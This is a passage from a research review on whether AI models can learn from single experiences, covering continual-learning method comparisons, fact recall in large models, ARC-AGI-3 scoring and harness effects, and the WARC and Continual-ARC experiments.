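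The results depended on what was changing. When the model had to learn three unrelated skills in turn (software tool use, finance questions, and biology), GEPA learned finance very quickly but lost nearly all of the gain during the biology stage. SDFT was the only method to finish at or above the model's original level on all three. Cartridges and In-Place TTT mostly stayed flat or got worse.

Another test used Wikipedia facts that had changed between November 2025 and February 2026, with 500 for each month. It also measured whether training damaged the model's recall of facts that had not changed. In the first version, many of the "changes" were only differences in formatting, and the scoring gave no credit for partly correct answers. Several methods seemed to badly damage recall of unchanged facts in that version. With SDFT, the score on them fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 on a scale from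 0 to 1. In a cleaned-up version, this damage largely disappeared, but so did most of the learning. Ordinary training and SDFT left the model's score on the changed facts about the same as before. SDPO and GRPO reached about 0.22 on those facts in the last month, compared with 0.17 for SDPO's untrained baseline.

The training schedule helps explain this. The model went through each month's 500 facts once, in about 16 gradient steps. This is close to a test of whether ordinary training can learn from a single exposure, and the model failed it. The small learning rate made success unlikely, but the researchers chose it because larger ones could make the model collapse.

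In a third test, the model predicted from companies' annual reports whether their shares would rise or fall. SDFT and Cartridges worked best under gradual change from year to year, while GRPO and the two text-based methods did badly on future years. SDFT's best result was about 62 per cent, but the test had only 50 reports a year, so chance could explain much of the difference from 50 per cent.

The last test was a series of linked tasks in an email program. With a file of lessons, a larger model's success rate on three-step tasks rose from 32 to 47 per cent. Training the 8-billion-weight model on the larger model's successful attempts raised its score from zero to 40 per cent, but this took more than 1,200 recorded attempts, far more than one trial.

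None of the eight methods did well on every kind of change, so a system that learns while in use may need more than one. But the comparison doesn't show whether such a system needs to change its weights, because none of the methods could search a store of past records. Searching such a store would be the obvious method to try for changed facts on Wikipedia.

### Turning one experience into many examples

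People who defend storing experiences in weights can reply that a single experience can be turned into many training examples. A model can write its own rewordings and train on those, as in SEAL. Results from O'Neill and colleagues and from Xu and colleagues both suggest that training on about 20 varied examples works far better than repeating one example as many times.

Lampinen and colleagues object that whoever writes the examples has to guess which future uses will matter. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) found that training Gemini 2.5 Flash on rewritten versions of one set of facts helped it draw conclusions from those facts, but brought no measurable improvement on a second set that they hadn't rewritten.

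A system could reduce this problem by rewriting every new fact as it arrived. It might not need to foresee every use of the fact, since plain rewordings closed most of the gap in O'Neill's experiment. Rewriting would take extra computation for each fact, much of it for facts that nobody will ever ask about.

But the rewriting needs a fast memory. In O'Neill's experiment, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, wrote the 24 examples with the fact in its context. A system that learned about the tarn this way would have to keep the colleague's remark in its context or in a file until it finished training, much as the hippocampus may hold an experience until the neocortex has learned it.

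### Whether stronger models do better

Most of these experiments used small models, and O'Neill and colleagues didn't run their sequence of twenty facts on any model with more than 4 billion weights. The largest models store much more. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the text preceding it in the original article. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four separate questions about it, two of them in reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but without reasoning first they failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent.

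The failures were concentrated where we would expect from the experiments on small models. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5 per cent of facts from popular pages and 94.5 per cent from obscure ones, but it could recall only 63 per cent of the stored obscure facts, compared with 85 per cent of the stored popular ones. GPT-5 did worse on reversed questions (74 per cent) than on direct ones (83 per cent). When Calderon and colleagues offered a choice of answers, reversed questions were no harder, so the models could recognise answers that they couldn't produce, just as people recognise far more than they can recall.

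Reasoning before answering can help a model recall facts stored in its weights, but not facts it never learned in training. This recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the stored facts that models couldn't recall directly. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), the three strongest models tested, with reasoning on, failed to recall any correct answer for only 2 to 3 per cent of little-known facts. Smaller models gain less. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026), reasoning raised the share of facts that Gemma-4-12B knew from 10.0 to 11.7 per cent in English, and about three-quarters remained completely unknown to it.

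These results weaken the claim that networks can't use what is in their weights. They are much weaker evidence about one-trial learning, because a model's training data probably repeats most facts on Wikipedia many times and in many wordings. The study by Chaudhry and colleagues is more relevant because they invented the facts and taught them to the model. After they trained the model to reason about what it had learned, it could combine two separate facts about as well as if it had all the facts in its context. Unlike rewriting, this reasoning training also worked for facts that were not part of the practice.

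Pure reversals remained difficult. When asked for the name of a free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken, the model went through invented people one by one, recalled what each was known for, and checked whether it matched. This sometimes worked, but the model often made mistakes when checking, and it did much better when the facts were in its context. The method also works only if the model comes up with the right name. The experiment had only 120 names, but someone who asks what the grey tag is called gives the model no list of words to try.

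## Whether machines need more trials than people on unfamiliar tasks

If nobody had told Ana about the tarn, she would have had to work out the lift by pressing the button for the fourth floor, seeing that nothing happened and trying something else. People learn many games and gadgets this way, often within minutes. To find out whether a machine needs more trials than a person, we need to give both of them tasks that neither has seen before and count their attempts.

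The best-known test of this kind is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. François Chollet, one of the foundation's founders, designed the test. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can.

### Games without instructions

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or, in some games, undo a move. The player isn't told what the keys do or what counts as winning. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones, so a player who forgets them gets stuck. The designers left out letters, numbers and recognisable pictures to reduce the advantage of knowing a particular language or culture. Anyone can play 25 of the games, while the other 110 are private, harder and deliberately unlike the public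 ones.

The score depends on how many actions a system takes. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives a system that is slower than the human baseline this score for a level:

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

Here $h$ is the baseline number of actions and $a$ is the number the system took. If the baseline is 20 actions, a system that takes 25 gets 64 per cent, one that takes 40 gets 25 per cent, and one that takes 100 gets 4 per cent. ARC Prize stops the attempt at about that point. A system that beats the baseline can earn a small bonus, which can make up for a slower level in the same game. Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. In a game with six levels the weights add up to 21, so a system that played the first five at the baseline pace and failed the last would get 15/21, or 71 per cent. Only actions in the game count, so a system can spend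 any amount of time between moves reasoning, writing code or running calculations.

To set the baseline, ARC Prize paid members of the public about $130 to spend 90 minutes at a test centre in San Francisco, plus $5 for each game they solved. About ten people tried each game once, and a typical attempt lasted seven minutes. The baseline for each level was the median number of actions among the people who completed it. ARC Prize had first used the second-best player's count, but a single lucky choice could then set the baseline.

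ARC Prize says that people can solve 100 per cent of the games, meaning that at least two people finished each one. But the figures in its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to only 145 complete wins in 342 plays of the public games, or 42 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent on them. A system that scores 100 per cent does far better than the average person, because it finishes every game about as efficiently as the median person among those who got through each level.

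### From half a per cent to 100 per cent

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model scored 0.5 per cent. In May, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent.

The later scores depend heavily on the harness. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward the notes a model selects. A second harness, the "provider adapter", also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the conversation when it gets long. The table shows scores on the private games that ARC Prize uses for companies' models. The standard-harness scores in the last three rows come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the foundation's December results.

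| Model | Month in 2026 | Keeping its own notes | Keeping its reasoning too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96 per cent of levels. Deep networks therefore don't always need far more experience than people to learn a new task, at least when they start with as much training as Astra had.

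News coverage often compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that these figures come from different harnesses. With the standard harness for both, Astra scored 55 points higher than Sol. Preserving Astra's reasoning added another 37 points. So a better model and better memory of its own reasoning both made a large difference.

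### What the model could carry forward

OpenAI had already found the memory problem in July. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in which a model sees a few examples of a rule all at once and applies it to a new case. It could evidently work out unfamiliar rules, so its score of 7.8 per cent on the games was puzzling.

OpenAI's researchers examined the model's attempts and found two likely causes in the harness. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans or guesses behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. A screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record could hold only about 42 screens, and a single late level can take 50 actions.

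OpenAI changed both settings so that the model kept its reasoning and had a summary of the text that was previously dropped. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote a sixth as much text. The model's weights were the same in both runs, so the improvement came from the information it could retain between moves.

The experiment doesn't show how much each setting contributed, because the published comparison changed both at once. OpenAI also trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so removing that reasoning put the model in an unfamiliar situation as well as taking away information. Even 38 per cent is below OpenAI's estimate for the average tester, so poor memory explains only part of the model's difficulty.

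Astra's results suggest that the memory reduces how much the model has to reason before each move, because it can build on its earlier conclusions instead of reconstructing the game every turn. With the standard harness, Astra's score rose from 38.6 per cent at medium reasoning effort to 62.7 per cent at the maximum. With the adapter, effort hardly mattered, and Constantin reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent even with its reasoning effort set to "none". At that setting there was presumably little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the benefit may have come from keeping the rest of the conversation.

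These results seem to conflict with those of Belcak and colleagues, whose models did about as well with a summary after every action as with their whole history. The tasks may explain the difference. A model fixing software can reopen a file if its summary left something out. The rules of an ARC game aren't written down anywhere, so a model that loses what it has inferred has to take more actions to infer it again.

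An external store can also preserve this information. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Retrodict, a harness that records every screen and requires its agent's guess about the rules to reproduce what the record shows before the agent acts on it. Retrodict scored 99.9 per cent on the public games. ARC Prize warns against treating such scores as evidence of progress towards AGI, because designers can tailor a harness to games they have seen. But in general, a system with a complete record can save trials by testing a new idea against old experience without taking another action.

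In the 2026 competition, systems had to play private games offline on limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one system that was built on an open model and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. It did not train any weights on the test games, and it scored 75.56 per cent on the public leaderboard. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the final with 72.56 per cent and that the grand prize of $700,000 went unclaimed.

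A good record isn't enough if the model can't interpret its observations. A team at Duke University gave Claude Opus 4.6 a harness that let it search its history with code. The harness raised the model's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent in one game, but in another the model scored 0 with or without it.

There is also a dispute about which settings are fair. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes Chollet as ruling out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepting general settings available to every customer. That seems reasonable for a comparison with people, because they also played with their ordinary memory intact.

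### Why an action is not quite a trial

A player spends some actions learning the rules and the rest carrying out a plan. ARC Prize estimates how many actions people spend on each by comparing the number used in the best first attempts with the fewest that a player who already knew the game would need. The headline result for Astra doesn't separate the two. Astra could have beaten the median person by planning shorter routes, even if it needed as many observations as that person to learn the rules.

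Thinking time doesn't count towards the score, which makes this more likely, since a model can compare many routes before it moves. Astra's run at 99.9 per cent cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the human testers cost less than $20 a game. The comparison is still useful, because in many real situations a mistake costs more than computation. If every wrong guess broke the lift, Ana's employer would pay for more thought. But the score measures only how efficiently a player uses actions.

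Prior training complicates the comparison as well. The games require only basic ideas about objects, space, simple physics and goals, which people already have. But a company can generate thousands of similar games and train a model on them. The ARC Prize Foundation thinks something like this happened with its earlier tests, whether or not companies intended it. In the foundation's testing, Gemini 3's reasoning matched numbers to the colours that ARC puzzles use, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours.

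A model with such practice would still have to discover the rules of each private game. It would resemble Harlow's monkeys, which learned new problems fast after practicing on hundreds of others, whereas the people in San Francisco had no practice on lookalike games. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) raises a further concern that a person and a model can act with equal efficiency without having learned the same concepts. Astra may not think about a game as a person would, since ARC Prize found that it wrote the rules as logical statements and invented a shorthand for keeping track of the game.

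The games are also short and simple compared with most jobs. They behave the same way every time, they change only when the player acts, and the screen shows nearly everything that matters. Most importantly for one-trial learning, ARC Prize scores each game separately, so a system can forget everything at the end of a game without lowering its score. It could therefore get a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 and still forget between sessions, as Patel complains that models do.

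### How many exposures one rule takes

Onoda, Kawano and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of planning in *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* by letting people choose the moves. Their model, WARC, a small network with 35 million weights, received recordings of people playing games that were not in its training data and predicted the next screen after every move. It then received the real screen and updated its weights with 20 gradient steps, using a mixture of recent and older moves.

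Copying the previous screen would get 98.8 per cent of the cells right, because most of them don't change. Onoda and colleagues therefore scored only the cells that a particular rule changed. One rule, for example, was that a certain tile rotates any object that lands on it. They counted each time a rule took effect as one exposure. They tracked 69 rules in 20 games, and considered a rule learned once the model's average accuracy over all exposures so far reached 70 per cent and stayed there.

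WARC learned half of the rules within 36 exposures and 62 per cent of them within 100. The criterion makes learning look slower than it was, because early mistakes stay in the average. A model that got the first 11 exposures completely wrong and all later ones completely right would need 37 exposures to reach 70 per cent. Even so, WARC was far from learning in one trial. The recordings can't provide a matching figure for people, because they show only what people did, not what they expected to happen.

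With its weights frozen, WARC learned few rules. When its weights were updated, it could see a rule at work in one recording and predict the rule's effects in others, even for moves it had not seen, so it had not just memorised screens. These results support the view that a network can learn during use by changing its weights, though WARC also depended on a store of earlier moves to practise on.

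Onoda and colleagues compared WARC with a language model, Qwen3.8-Flash, that had the whole game so far in its context. The language model was the best of the alternatives to WARC, but it learned fewer than half as many rules as WARC within 100 exposures. However, predicting thousands of coloured cells as text is an unusual task for a language model, and WARC had trained on other ARC games. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about learning from context in general, especially since the best players of ARC-AGI-3 rely on context.

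### Learning from one job to the next

A person who learns on the job should get faster at familiar tasks over time and better at new tasks of the same kind. Lenton, Arif and Mahmood built a test of both in *Continual-ARC* (2026). They argue that earlier tests mostly covered a single field such as coding, which a model may already know well, or presented each problem only once.

The test uses puzzles from ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle has a hidden rule for turning one grid into another. A system works through 200 puzzles based on 25 rules. Each rule comes up for a few puzzles, is absent for around thirty, and then returns with a new grid, so remembering an old answer doesn't help. The system can request worked examples, and it is told whether each of its answers is right. Each example and each wrong answer adds one penalty point, and failing a puzzle brings the maximum penalty of 16. A system that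 solved a puzzle after three examples and one wrong answer would get 4 points.

At the end, Lenton and colleagues freeze the system and give it 100 new puzzles with the old rules and 100 with rules it has not seen. They compare its costs with those of an identical system whose memory they wipe before every puzzle. If memory cuts the cost from 8 points to 4, for example, the saving is 50 per cent. The table shows the savings on the old rules for two language models, of which Qwen3.5-9B is the weaker.

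| What the system kept between puzzles | Qwen3.5-9B | GLM-5.3 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notes it chose to write | −1% | 12% |
| Notes, with expert advice on what to save and how to use it | 3% | 74% |
| Every worked example it had paid for | 37% | 44% |
| A tested program for each rule | 65% | 81% |
| Changes to its weights | 57% | not tested |

Without advice, the models wrote notes that were less useful than an automatic copy of the examples, and GLM's saving of 12 per cent could be due to chance. GLM's saving rose to 74 per cent when experts told it to check and store one program for each rule, so it had enough storage space but hadn't been writing the right things. The same advice hardly helped Qwen, but Qwen's saving rose to 34 per cent when GLM wrote its notes and both models had the advice. A weak model can therefore benefit from well-chosen notes written by another model.

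Agno, a software vendor, reported a larger effect of this kind from its own test on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 37 per cent without notes and 96 per cent with notes from a stronger model's earlier play. But such notes can work like a printed walkthrough, which helps a player finish one game without making them better at games in general.

When the systems faced rules they had never seen, notes and saved programs reduced the effort of learning them little or not at all, whereas changing Qwen's weights reduced it by 29 per cent. This is some of the best evidence so far that weights can hold a general skill at a kind of task, which notes don't easily capture.

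The weight updates were far from one-trial learning, though. Between puzzles, Lenton and colleagues trained an adapter to imitate how GLM would have replied in the situations Qwen had met, and they gave GLM expert advice that they withheld from Qwen. Part of the gain on new rules may therefore come from copying a better player rather than learning from experience. But GLM's notes gave Qwen no comparable gain on new rules, so a good teacher alone wasn't enough. The gain grew when the system served two or four users with different puzzles. O'Neill and colleagues likewise found that varied training examples work better than repetition.

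Both models are much weaker than Astra, and a stronger one might write better notes. Lenton and colleagues also compare each system only with a forgetful copy of itself. Comparing the systems with people would require bringing the same people back for many sessions and measuring how much help they needed each time. ARC Prize's testers played each game only once.
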